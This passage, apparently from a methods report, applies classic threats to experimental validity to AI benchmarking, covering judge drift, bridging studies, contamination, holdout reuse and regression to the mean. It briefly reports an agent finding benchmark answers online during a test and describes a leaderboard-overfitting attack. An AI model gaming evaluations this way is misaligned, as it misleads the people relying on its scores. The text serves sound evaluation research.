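Software often has to find the answer in a free-form response before it can be scored. When Li and colleagues ran the Qwen model on TruthfulQA, their original software found an answer in 44% of the model's responses and marked the other 56% wrong. Rewording the questions changed how the model phrased its responses, and so how many the software could find an answer in. The resulting change in score looked like a change in the model's knowledge.

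The same fault could produce the whole 12-point rise in the refusal test. Suppose the update has no effect on refusals, and the model refuses 74% of the requests in both tests. The developer counts refusals by searching for ten stock phrases, such as "I can't help with that". The model refuses 12% of the requests with phrases that aren't on the list, so the first count is 62%. Before the second test, an engineer adds the missing phrases, and the count rises to 74%.

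Even if nobody edits the list of refusal phrases, a model update can distort the measured refusal rate by teaching the model to refuse in words that happen to be on the list. Scoring a frozen copy of the old model as a control would not reveal this problem, because the old model still uses the old words. The control would only reveal an engineer's additions to the list, which would raise the old model's score too.

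Fixing a bug in scoring software can introduce another, as happened to Li and colleagues. They judged a model's answer by comparing the probabilities of two labels, but their software checked only the 50 most likely next words. Usually neither label was among them, and the software returned a default answer, so the model seemed completely unaffected by changes in wording. The researchers noticed the bug only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

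The statistical analysis is also part of the instrument. To calculate a time horizon, analysts fit a curve of success against task length. METR (2026) found that its software had been wrongly penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones, although no model was retested.

### Judges

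Vaghasiya and colleagues found the worst agreement with experts on LiveMCPBench, where experts judged 29 of 95 verdicts wrong. In every run of this benchmark, a model judge writes new criteria for each task and then grades the agent against them, so an agent may face stricter criteria in one run than in another. Over 23 complete runs of one agent, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. This range includes variation in the agent's own work, so it doesn't show how much the judge contributed. Testers could measure the judge's contribution by having it grade the same saved runs repeatedly.

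In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) isolated the effect of the judge by giving the same research proposals to older and newer versions of several model judges. Qwen 3.6 was more generous than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread), although many testers assume that a newer judge is stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each one.

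What testers should do depends on how the new judge differs from the old one. If it is uniformly stricter, they can adjust the old scores. If it ranks the answers differently, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce its ranking, so it has to regrade the old answers. If it gives nearly every answer the same score, testers shouldn't use it to compare answers.

A new judge can classify individual answers differently from the old one and still produce the same average. Suppose it no longer counts 8% of the answers as refusals but counts a different 8% that the old judge did not. The refusal rate stays at 62%, although the two judges disagree on 16% of the answers. The developer may still get a false result if the model update makes one of those two kinds of answer more common.

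### A bridging study

When a harness changes, testers can link the old scores to the new ones by running a frozen control in both versions. This is called a *bridging study*. Suppose the developer replaces the harness between the two refusal tests and then runs the old model again in the new harness:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 62% | 69% |
| **Updated model** | not run | 74% |

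The calculation is the same as for the changed judge. The change of harness accounts for 7 of the 12 points, and the other 5 are the update's effect in the new harness.

The updated model would have scored 67% in the old harness only if the change of harness shifts both models' scores equally. Subtracting 7 points from every new score to make it comparable with the old ones relies on the same assumption. To test it, the developer needs a fourth run, with the updated model in the old harness. A result near 67% would support the assumption. If the result were 62%, the update would have no effect in the old harness and a 5-point effect in the new one, so a single 7-point correction would be wrong.

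The fourth run needs a lot of data. With 1,000 requests per run, treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for that 5-point discrepancy is about −1 to 11 points. This includes zero, so even a result of 62% would not clearly refute the assumption. Using the same requests in all four runs and comparing the results request by request usually gives a more precise estimate.

When METR changed its test software, it ran a bridging study that tested five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's estimated time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Only GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, showed statistically significant differences in their task scores, and both did better in the old software. A correction based on those two would have been wrong for the Claude models. On the new set of tasks, the two systems gave very similar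 results for all three models METR compared, so a correction estimated on one set of tasks may not apply to another.

The choice of common harness also matters. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, but 73.6% and 69.8%, respectively, in their own makers' harnesses. The 3.8-point gap is only about two of the 53 tasks, so it is weak evidence that the makers' harnesses favour one model. A buyer choosing between the makers' products should still compare the models in those harnesses.

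A bridging study is impossible once the old model or the old harness is gone. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

### Grading old and new answers together

For essay tests, Campbell and Stanley suggested shuffling the essays from before and after the treatment and giving them to a grader who doesn't know which came first. Any change in the grader's standards then affects both sets. For classroom research, they recommended recordings, so that judges could rate excerpts from both groups and both occasions in random order.

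The same method works for model judges. The developer saves every answer from the first test, mixes them in random order with the answers from the second, and sends them all to one version of the judge. If each answer goes in a separate request, fatigue and earlier answers don't affect the scores as they can with human raters. Random order is still useful because an update to the judge partway through would affect both tests about equally. To keep the judge blind to which test an answer came from, the developer should remove model names, dates and any formatting that only one harness adds.

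Regrading saved answers does not require access to the old model, and it can separate the judge's effect from others. Suppose both the judge and the harness changed between the tests. The old judge counted 62% of the old model's saved answers as refusals and the new judge counts 66%, so the change of judge accounts for 4 points. When the old model is run again in the new harness with the new judge, its refusal rate is 69%. The other 3 points come from the harness or from some other event between the tests. The updated model's refusal rate is 74%, and the remaining 5-point difference is the effect of the update.

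Two models can still sound different after their labels are removed. If the updated model opens every refusal with a new stock sentence, a judge may respond to that sentence instead of to what the model did. Developers also need to save any evidence the judge consults, such as the changing web pages in Huang and colleagues' study.

### Fixed judges, anchor items and human checks

The simplest protection is to keep using the same version of the judge with the same instructions, preferably on the developer's own machines. A fixed judge can still be consistently wrong, so testers should check it on the kind of material they are evaluating. The Mistral version that gave almost every research proposal the same score could still distinguish good computer code from bad.

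If the judge may change without notice, testers can have the current judge regrade *anchor items*, a fixed set of answers that people have already graded, at regular intervals. Because the answers and the human grades stay the same, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades points to a change in the judge rather than in the product being tested.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this method on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, using grades from real model judges. Partway through, the judge changed from one Gemini model to another, which raised average scores by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regraded after every fifth answer, the method detected the change in all 60 trials on assistant responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one regraded after every twentieth answer, it detected the change in only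 4 of 60 trials for each type of answer.

Too few anchors can also make a change in the judge look like a change in the product. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the small set of anchors reacted so slowly that the method wrongly reported a worse product in 48 of 60 trials on assistant responses. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation is common, but it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

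Anchors are useful only if they resemble the answers the judge will grade. In Zhang and Yang's study, GPT-5.5 was stricter than its predecessor by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 anchors, but by 0.73 on the larger set. Anchors taken entirely from an old model's answers may not show how a judge grades the new model's style.

Human spot checks address this by sampling current answers from both models. The checks take a lot of time, about 11 minutes per task for the experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose people check 100 answers from each model and find that the judge wrongly counted 10% as refusals in both samples. The 95% interval for the difference between the two error rates extends about 8 points either way, so the judge's bias could account for the update's entire 5-point effect. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way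 would take about 1,700 answers from each model.

It takes less work to check only the requests on which the judge gave the two models different verdicts, since only those contribute to the difference in scores. This finds differences that the judge falsely reported but not those it missed, so reviewers should also see some requests on which the verdicts agreed, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Reviewers' standards drift as well, so it helps to mix in a few answers that the same people graded weeks earlier.

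## Testing effects: measurement that changes later scores

Taking a test can change a person's score on a later one, an effect Campbell and Stanley called *testing*. They reported that people new to IQ tests gain as much as three to five points on average on their second, even if nobody tells them their first score or which questions they missed. On personality tests, people usually seem better adjusted the second time, perhaps because they have worked out what the test is for.

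In a human uplift study, a randomised control group accounts for the effect of the first test on later scores, because both groups take both tests. But it can't remove the *interaction of testing and treatment*, in which the first test changes how well the treatment works. Campbell and Stanley's example is a film against anti-Semitism. Some viewers might enjoy its love story without noticing the message, but they are unlikely to miss it if they have just answered 100 questions about their attitudes to Jews. The film might therefore change attitudes only in audiences who took the first test.

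There was little evidence for this worry in 1963. Most of the studies that Campbell and Stanley cited found no interaction between the first test and the treatment, and in the rest the first test made the treatment less effective. Campbell and Stanley still usually preferred to leave out the first test, since random assignment makes the groups comparable without it.

### What reacts when the subject is a model

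A stored model with no memory can't mature or learn from a test, because its weights don't change. The IQ gain therefore has no counterpart in such a model.

A developer can learn from a test and use what it learned to build the next model. Campbell and Stanley pointed out that in a study of weight loss, the first weigh-in may itself prompt people to lose weight, because they see the number and act on it. A developer that sees a score of 62% may also act on it, so the unit that reacts to the test is the developer together with its line of models.

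Training on test items could produce the whole 12-point rise in the refusal test. Suppose the model refuses 620 of 1,000 harmful requests. An engineer pairs each of the 380 requests it answered with a refusal and adds them to the training data for the safety update. The updated model learns to refuse 120 of those requests and nothing else. It now scores 74% on the test but still refuses only 62% of new requests. A frozen control would not expose the problem, because the frozen copy receives no training.

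Training contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can be unintentional. If somebody posts a benchmark's answers online, a developer that collects web pages for training may collect the answers too. An agent with internet access can also find them during the test, as Cursor discovered. Cutting off internet access prevents this search-time leakage but not training contamination.

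A developer can also tune a model to a test without copying any items, for example by trying 20 versions of the standing instructions and keeping whichever scores highest. Only part of the improvement will carry over to requests other than those 1,000.

Red-teamers, the people a developer hires to attack its model, get better with practice. Suppose the old model refuses 62% of their attempts in the first round. By the second round they have learned which tricks work, and the old model would refuse only 55%. The updated model, tested in that round, refuses 67%. The developer sees a gain of 5 points, although the update raised the refusal rate by 12. (This could also count as instrumentation, since the red-teamers are part of the measuring tool.) The developer can correct for the practice effect by having the red-teamers attack both models in the second round, without telling them which is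 which.

### The Solomon four-group design

In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that measures both the effect of a first test and its interaction with the treatment. It adds two groups that skip the first test:

R  O<sub>1</sub>  X  O<sub>2</sub>
R  O<sub>3</sub>   –   O<sub>4</sub>
R         X  O<sub>5</sub>
R          –   O<sub>6</sub>

For the refusal test, the developer can randomly assign requests instead of people. It writes 2,000 harmful requests, picks 1,000 at random for the first test, and locks the others away until the update is finished. Then the updated model and a frozen copy of the old one both answer all 2,000. Two groups of requests are enough, because both models can answer the same request without affecting each other. Suppose these are the refusal rates:

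| | Old model | Updated model | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests from the first test** | 62% | 76% | 14 points |
| **Unseen requests** | 62% | 68% | 6 points |

The interaction is 14 − 6 = 8 points. In the algebra of the first section, where Z is 1 for requests from the first test, u is 6, k is 8, and t is 0 because the old model can't learn from being tested. The update does raise the refusal rate on requests from the first test by 14 points, so that result is internally valid. But the public will mostly send requests that the developer never tested, and 6 points is the better estimate for those. The average of the two rows, 10 points, is not an accurate estimate for either kind of request.

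If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 2 to 14 points. With only 100 requests in each group, it would extend about 18 points on either side of the estimate, and the developer would learn almost nothing. Even a clear interaction does not prove that the developer trained on the test, because a model that recognises familiar requests as a test could produce the same pattern.

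The developer has to split the requests at random before anyone studies the results of the first test, and remove near-duplicates. If the locked set contains reworded copies of requests from the first test, training on the originals will raise both scores and the interaction will look too small. The locked requests work only once, because they belong in the top row as soon as engineers read the results and start fixing the failures.

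With people, the Solomon four-group design needs twice as many groups as a simple two-group experiment. Campbell and Stanley thought it might not be worth more than double the effort if researchers only want to know whether the treatment worked. Two randomised groups with a single test at the end are enough for that purpose.

### How feedback uses up a holdout set

A *holdout set* is data that developers keep out of training so that they can estimate how well a model will do on new cases. If they choose the model without any knowledge of the holdout set, the estimate is unbiased. For several models chosen in advance, a standard result limits how far the scores can stray:

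P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Here n is the number of items and k is the number of models. With 4,000 items and one model, the score is within 2.1 points of its true value with at least 95% probability. With 1,000 models, all the scores are within 3.6 points. Testing many models widens the margin only modestly because k affects it only through its logarithm.

The formula stops applying once developers use one score to decide what to submit next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a leaderboard that shows why. An attacker who knows none of the answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and sees each list's score. The attacker then discards the lists that scored below 50% and answers each question by majority vote of the rest. The remaining lists beat chance by only about 0.6 percentage points on average, but the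 vote adds up these small advantages. The final list should score about 61%, compared with about 53% for the best single list, but it would still score 50% on new questions.

This false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), so four times as many submissions about double it. Developers rarely guess at random, but they do something similar when they try many small changes and combine the ones that raised the score.

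Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) got a similar result in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using a procedure that looks quite careful. They randomly generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Using the holdout set only to check the attributes was enough to make its score misleading.

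Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst submits a model, and the program compares the model's scores on the training and holdout sets. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score plus a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single holdout item has much influence on what the analyst sees. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores.

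With this method, the number of questions a developer can safely ask about the holdout set grows exponentially with the set's size, as long as few of them count against the budget. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. But its answers could be off by up to 4 points, which is a large error for a developer trying to detect a 5-point improvement. A language model's training data is also very different from a set of test items, so the developer would need something else to compare with the holdout score. It could publish half of the benchmark for this purpose and allow access to the other half only through the program.

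Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder method for leaderboards. It reports a new score only when that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If the best so far is 74% and the margin is 1 point, a participant whose new version scores 74.6% still sees 74%, while a score of 76.2% is rounded and reported as 76%. The reported score can rise by a whole point at most 100 times, so even a participant who submits thousands of versions learns little about the test items. In the worst case, though, halving the error in the reported score takes about eight times as many items.

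The Ladder is weaker against participants with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so someone with ten accounts would force the organiser to use about ten times as many items. Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout helps against training contamination, because they limit what developers learn from scores but don't stop the items from leaking.

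In practice, reuse may do much less damage than these attacks suggest. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a competition on Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests. The ordinary leaderboard had produced little overfitting, and the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking. They suggest that people who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

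### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how training contamination and faulty items can make each other worse. Its 500 tasks come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects, so training on public code can easily expose a model to the answers. In February 2026, after the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

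The first is faulty tests. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests require a function name that the task description never mentions, so they reject correct solutions that use another name.

The second reason is training contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

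A model trained on the original fix has a large advantage on a faulty task, because the fix contains details that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software release that introduced it. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score. But OpenAI did not show that memory explains all 31 solutions, or estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

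Testers could look for suspiciously good results on other benchmarks too. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found errors in about 5% of the questions it checked from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A score well above 95% would therefore need an explanation, although a model can sometimes guess what a badly written question meant.

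OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It found much less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. However, OpenAI estimates that many SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken too.

### How much does familiarity raise scores?

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public test sets. Some of these models got strong leaderboard results without any meaningful ability to generalise. This shows that cheating would work, but not that developers of leading models do it or that accidental contamination with test data has effects as large.

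The best evidence on real models comes from testing them on new versions of old problems. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on mathematics problems rewritten to require the same calculation with different inputs. If models do worse on the new versions, they may have been familiar with the old ones, or the new inputs may be harder. The researchers therefore compared problems from the AIME, an American school competition, with Beyond-AIME, a similarly hard but much less widely used set. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on the new versions of the Beyond-AIME problems. The drop on the AIME problems was 13.2 points larger (95% interval 9.9 to 16.4), and it was larger for all 16 models.

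This comparison has the same structure as the Solomon table, except that the famous problems were not chosen at random. The control set makes it convincing. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, also found lower accuracy on reworded science questions, but tested only two small models. A model may also do worse on a reworded question because it is sensitive to phrasing, even if it never saw the original.

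*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found no statistically significant sign that developers optimise for the benchmarks they advertise. The study placed models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, then compared nine benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a result with ten on which none had. Optimisation should make models look more capable on the first group. They did, but only by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the usual pace of 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences about as large (p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37).

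Ho and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence that developers don't optimise for benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any one of eight developers had reported a single score on it, which is little indication of how hard anyone had worked to raise that score. They also left out systems built specifically for one benchmark, and if answers to both groups of benchmarks had leaked equally, the comparison would show no difference. Even 0.12 units could matter for rankings, because the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other.

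The two findings are compatible because familiarity can add more than 10 points on a famous set of problems and still have little effect on an average over many recent benchmarks. A buyer should therefore be much more suspicious of a high score on one old, public test than of a general trend across many tests.

### Private, fresh and rotating items

The simplest way to keep test items out of training data is not to publish them. OpenAI now favours privately written benchmarks such as GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty items. It is never complete when an outside tester evaluates a hosted model, because the tester has to send the items to the provider's servers. Even if the provider never looks at the items, a developer that receives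 a score after every attempt can tune its model to a private test, so the organiser also has to limit feedback.

Testers who publish their items can protect the files with a password or add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. The string works only if developers remove the files, and it misses copies that don't include it. Neither method protects the answers to tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, because those answers are also in the original projects.

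Fresh items avoid the problem for a while, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones. Suppose the developer writes a new set of harmful requests, and the updated model refuses 63% of them. The old model refused 62% of the original set, so the update seems to have achieved almost nothing. But if the old model refuses only 57% of the new requests, the update has raised the refusal rate by 6 percentage points. The developer therefore needs to run the unchanged old model on every new set as a control.

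Replacing a whole benchmark can also leave real model errors unnoticed. Vendrow and colleagues observe that researchers tend to abandon a benchmark once scores level off around 90% to 95%, and to blame the remaining errors on faulty questions. When Vendrow and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty questions in 15 such benchmarks, the best models still failed on some easy questions. Testers who care about reliability may want to repair an old benchmark instead of replacing it.

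As a compromise, testers can rotate items, replacing some each time and keeping the rest as a link to earlier scores. Suppose the developer replaces 250 of the 1,000 requests, chosen at random, before the second test. If the updated model refuses 76% of the 750 old requests and 68% of the 250 new ones, its overall score is 74%, the same 12-point rise as before. If the old model still refuses 62% of each group, reporting the groups separately would show that the update's effect is 8 points larger on the old requests than on the new ones. But with so few new requests, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 18 points. The developer would have to write more new requests each time, or combine the results of several updates, to distinguish the gap from chance.

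## Regression to the mean in selected items and models

Developers who want to improve a model often start with the test items it failed. If they give the same model those items again, it will usually solve some of them, because some of the failures were bad luck. *Regression to the mean* is the tendency of cases picked for extreme scores to score closer to the average on a second measurement. The second score can look like an improvement even if the model hasn't changed.

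Campbell and Stanley explained this threat at unusual length because even students who had taken advanced statistics courses often missed the basic idea.

### True values and luck

Suppose every score is the sum of a true value T, which stays the same, and noise e, which is new each time:

O<sub>1</sub> = T + e<sub>1</sub>
O<sub>2</sub> = T + e<sub>2</sub>

The noise averages zero and does not depend on the true value. A pupil with a very low first score probably has a low true value and also had bad luck. The true value is still low at the second test, but the bad luck probably won't recur.

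The size of the effect depends on r, the correlation between the two sets of scores. Here r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true values:

r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

If both sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and a straight line describes the relation between them, the expected second score is

E[O<sub>2</sub> | O<sub>1</sub>] = mean + r(O<sub>1</sub> − mean)

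In Campbell and Stanley's example, the mean score is 10 and the correlation between the two tests is 0.5. Pupils who scored 7 on the first test score an average of 10 + 0.5 × (7 − 10) = 8.5 on the second, although they have learned nothing.

Regression to the mean also appears when the tests are compared in reverse order. Pupils who scored 7 on the second test averaged 8.5 on the first, so they seem to have got worse. Campbell and Stanley recommended this reversed analysis as a check, and also recommended checking the spread of all the scores. The spread would shrink if low scorers were really catching up and high scorers were really declining, whereas regression to the mean leaves it the same.

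An extreme score doesn't always regress. If a developer tests a model in Portuguese because a customer needs it, and the refusal rate is very low, the developer has little reason to expect a higher rate next time. But if the developer tested 40 languages and picked Portuguese because it had the lowest rate, the low rate was probably partly due to chance.

### Rerunning an unchanged model

Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 items. A model solves 500 of them with a chance of 0.9 each and the other 500 with a chance of 0.2. On average it solves 450 + 100 = 550 items and fails 450. If the developer runs the same model again, these are the expected results:

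| | Solved in second run | Failed in second run |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in first run (550)** | 425 | 125 |
| **Failed in first run (450)** | 125 | 325 |

The model now solves 125 of its 450 earlier failures, or 28%. A developer who had trained the model between the runs and retested only the failures might credit the training with the whole gain. The full table shows that the model also lost 125 items it had solved before, so it scored 55% both times. The formula gives the same result. For these items r is just under 0.5, so the expected score of the failures is about half the mean.

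Other causes can also raise low scores, but they leave different patterns:

| Cause | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | Low scorers rise and high scorers fall, while the overall mean and spread stay the same |
| Floor or ceiling effect | Scores at 0% can only rise and scores at 100% can only fall |
| Practice | People who take the test again improve, whether or not they got the treatment |
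| Real gain | Treated cases improve more than untreated cases picked in the same way |

Regression to the mean can explain the entire 12-point rise in the refusal test if the developer used the first run to choose the requests, but none of it if the set was fixed before the developer saw any scores. Suppose the old model refuses 86% of a large pool of harmful requests, and its results on two runs have a correlation of 0.5. To make the test demanding, the developer selects 380 requests that the model answered and 620 that it refused, and reports 62% as the score before the update, which is 24 points below the pool's mean. On a second run, half of that gap closes and the unchanged model refuses 74%.

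### An untrained model that seemed to learn

*Self-training* means training a model on its own answers. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined whether self-training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at those it could already sometimes solve. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for three rounds. In one version they kept the model's answers that matched the known solution, and in another those that agreed with the majority of its attempts. For comparison, they trained other copies on answers from a stronger model, a method called *distillation*. They also ran the same evaluations on a frozen control, with 128 attempts at every problem.

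Some researchers count a problem as "expanded" if a model failed every attempt at it before training and solved it at least once afterwards. In one evaluation on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a frozen model failed every attempt at 25 of them. In the next evaluation it solved 7 of those 25, so 28% of its unsolved problems would count as expanded even though the model had no training between the two evaluations.

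All seven were solved only once in 128 attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing every attempt in one evaluation and a 63% chance of solving it at least once in the next. Chance alone can therefore easily put such a problem on the list of failures and later remove it.

Requiring two correct answers instead of one does not reliably remove false expansions. It removed all seven in the frozen comparison above, but Xu and colleagues had evaluated the untrained model before each of their training runs, which gave them 11 independent evaluations and 110 ordered pairs. Across these pairs, the stricter rule still reported expansions for 5.8% of the unsolved problems. In one run of majority-vote self-training, it had reported expansions for 1 of 21 unsolved problems, or 4.8%. A developer with only the first frozen comparison would have taken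 that 4.8% for a small real gain.

One rerun of a frozen control may therefore be too few. With four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimated rate of false expansions could range from 2.2% to 9.8%. It took nine evaluations to bring the estimate reliably within 2 percentage points of the figure from all 11.

Xu and colleagues then dropped the threshold. They pooled the 11 evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts at each problem, and used Fisher's exact test to compare the trained model's success rate with this baseline. The test calculates how likely such a high count of successes would be if training had changed nothing. They corrected for testing many problems. As a check, they held out each of the 11 untrained evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. They found no improvement in any of them.

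With this method, distillation clearly helped with more of the hardest problems than self-training did. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, distillation improved performance on between 8 and 11 in each training run, and self-training on at most 2. Of the 10 problems that the untrained model never solved, distillation improved performance on 5 across all its runs and majority-vote self-training on 2, a difference that could be due to chance. The study used one small model, and self-training might achieve more if it ran for longer than the study's roughly 270 steps.

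### Run-to-run variation

Regression to the mean occurs only when scores are noisy, and setting a model's temperature to zero does not remove all the noise. Xu and colleagues gave the untrained model the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero, with one answer per problem. The second time, it failed 9 problems it had solved before and solved 6 it had failed. If the model had been trained between the two runs, the training would have appeared to damage its performance.

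Much of this variation came from *batching*, in which a server processes several requests together. Batching can slightly alter the calculations and so occasionally change the model's next word. When the researchers sent 64 requests at a time, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between runs, compared with 4 when they sent one at a time. They could not eliminate the remaining changes, which may have come from other customers' requests on the same servers. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 attempts worked better, and only one problem then seemed to change.

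Training also adds random variation to results. Xu and colleagues repeated majority-vote self-training with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points in one run and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the other two. A developer who trains only one model can't tell how much of the result comes from the method and how much from the seed.

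Researchers tested whether self-training made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A test with 10 requests showed a 10-point drop in refusals, which disappeared with 50 requests. Three repetitions of the larger test gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant by itself, but the other two repetitions did not support it. The researchers concluded only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points.

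### When the model really does change

Regression to the mean also appears when two versions of a model have different strengths. Campbell and Stanley pointed out that regression depends on the correlation between two sets of scores, which can be low because of real differences as well as measurement error.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient has really improved. It divides the change in a score by the change that measurement error would typically produce. Cacioli gave pairs of models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and applied the index to every question. Accuracy rose only from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3 because the newer model did reliably better on 306 questions but reliably worse on 254. For half of these questions, the number of correct answers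 in ten attempts changed by at least nine.

Among the questions Cacioli analysed that the old model rarely solved, almost all changes in performance were improvements. Performance mostly got worse on the questions it usually solved. This pattern arises partly because Cacioli excluded questions that both versions always failed or always solved. A question the old model always failed was therefore kept only if the new model sometimes solved it, so performance on it had to improve.

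Cacioli also found no more declines (254) than shuffling the version labels would produce. Swapping labels only turns declines into gains or the reverse, so the total number of changes stays the same. The comparison can therefore show whether gains outnumber declines, but not whether the changes are noise.

Single answers at temperature zero were a poor guide to these changes. For a pair of Llama models, they missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes they showed were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question would be enough for fairly consistent scores.

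A developer who tests a new model only on the items the old model failed sees most of the gains and none of the losses. Rerunning the unchanged old model on those items as a control corrects for luck, because it shows how many the old model would solve on a second try. To measure the losses, the developer also has to test the new model on the items the old model solved.

### Benchmarks built from failures

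Some benchmark makers choose questions because current models fail them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, released in early 2025, has 2,500 expert questions. Its makers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). Low scores at its release were therefore partly a result of the filter, and a later rise may include some regression to the mean as well as progress.

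Selecting questions that one model failed can unfairly lower that model's score relative to others. Suppose a second model also scores 55%, like the one in the table above, but its strengths are unrelated to the first model's. On a benchmark built from the first model's 450 failures, the first model scores 28% on a fresh run and the second scores 55%. The 27-point gap comes entirely from the choice of questions. If both models found exactly the same questions hard, both would score 28%. Real models are somewhere in between, and models from one company may share more weaknesses with each other than with a rival's models.

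Rerunning the filter model removes the effect of luck from its score, but the test is still built around that model's weaknesses. To compare the models fairly, testers need questions chosen without either model, or a filter that treats both alike.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used a milder filter for a benchmark of 544 prompts that people find easy. They gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. The question also had to be simple and familiar, and it had to be surprising that a model would fail it. A question that each model solves 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

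The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Choosing questions that had caused mistakes makes sense for finding unreliable behaviour, but the results don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Two of the five filter models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the questions may also reflect some companies' weaknesses more than others'.

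Keeping only the questions that a model fails also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that a model solves 80% of the sound questions but never gives the keyed answer to a faulty one. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 of the 950 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Filtering may be one reason the rate is that high.

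The same caution applies to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which covered only tasks that its model had not solved consistently. The faulty tasks its engineers found make up about 16% of the full benchmark. The unreviewed tasks may have faults too, but probably at a lower rate.

### Matching images for a new ImageNet test

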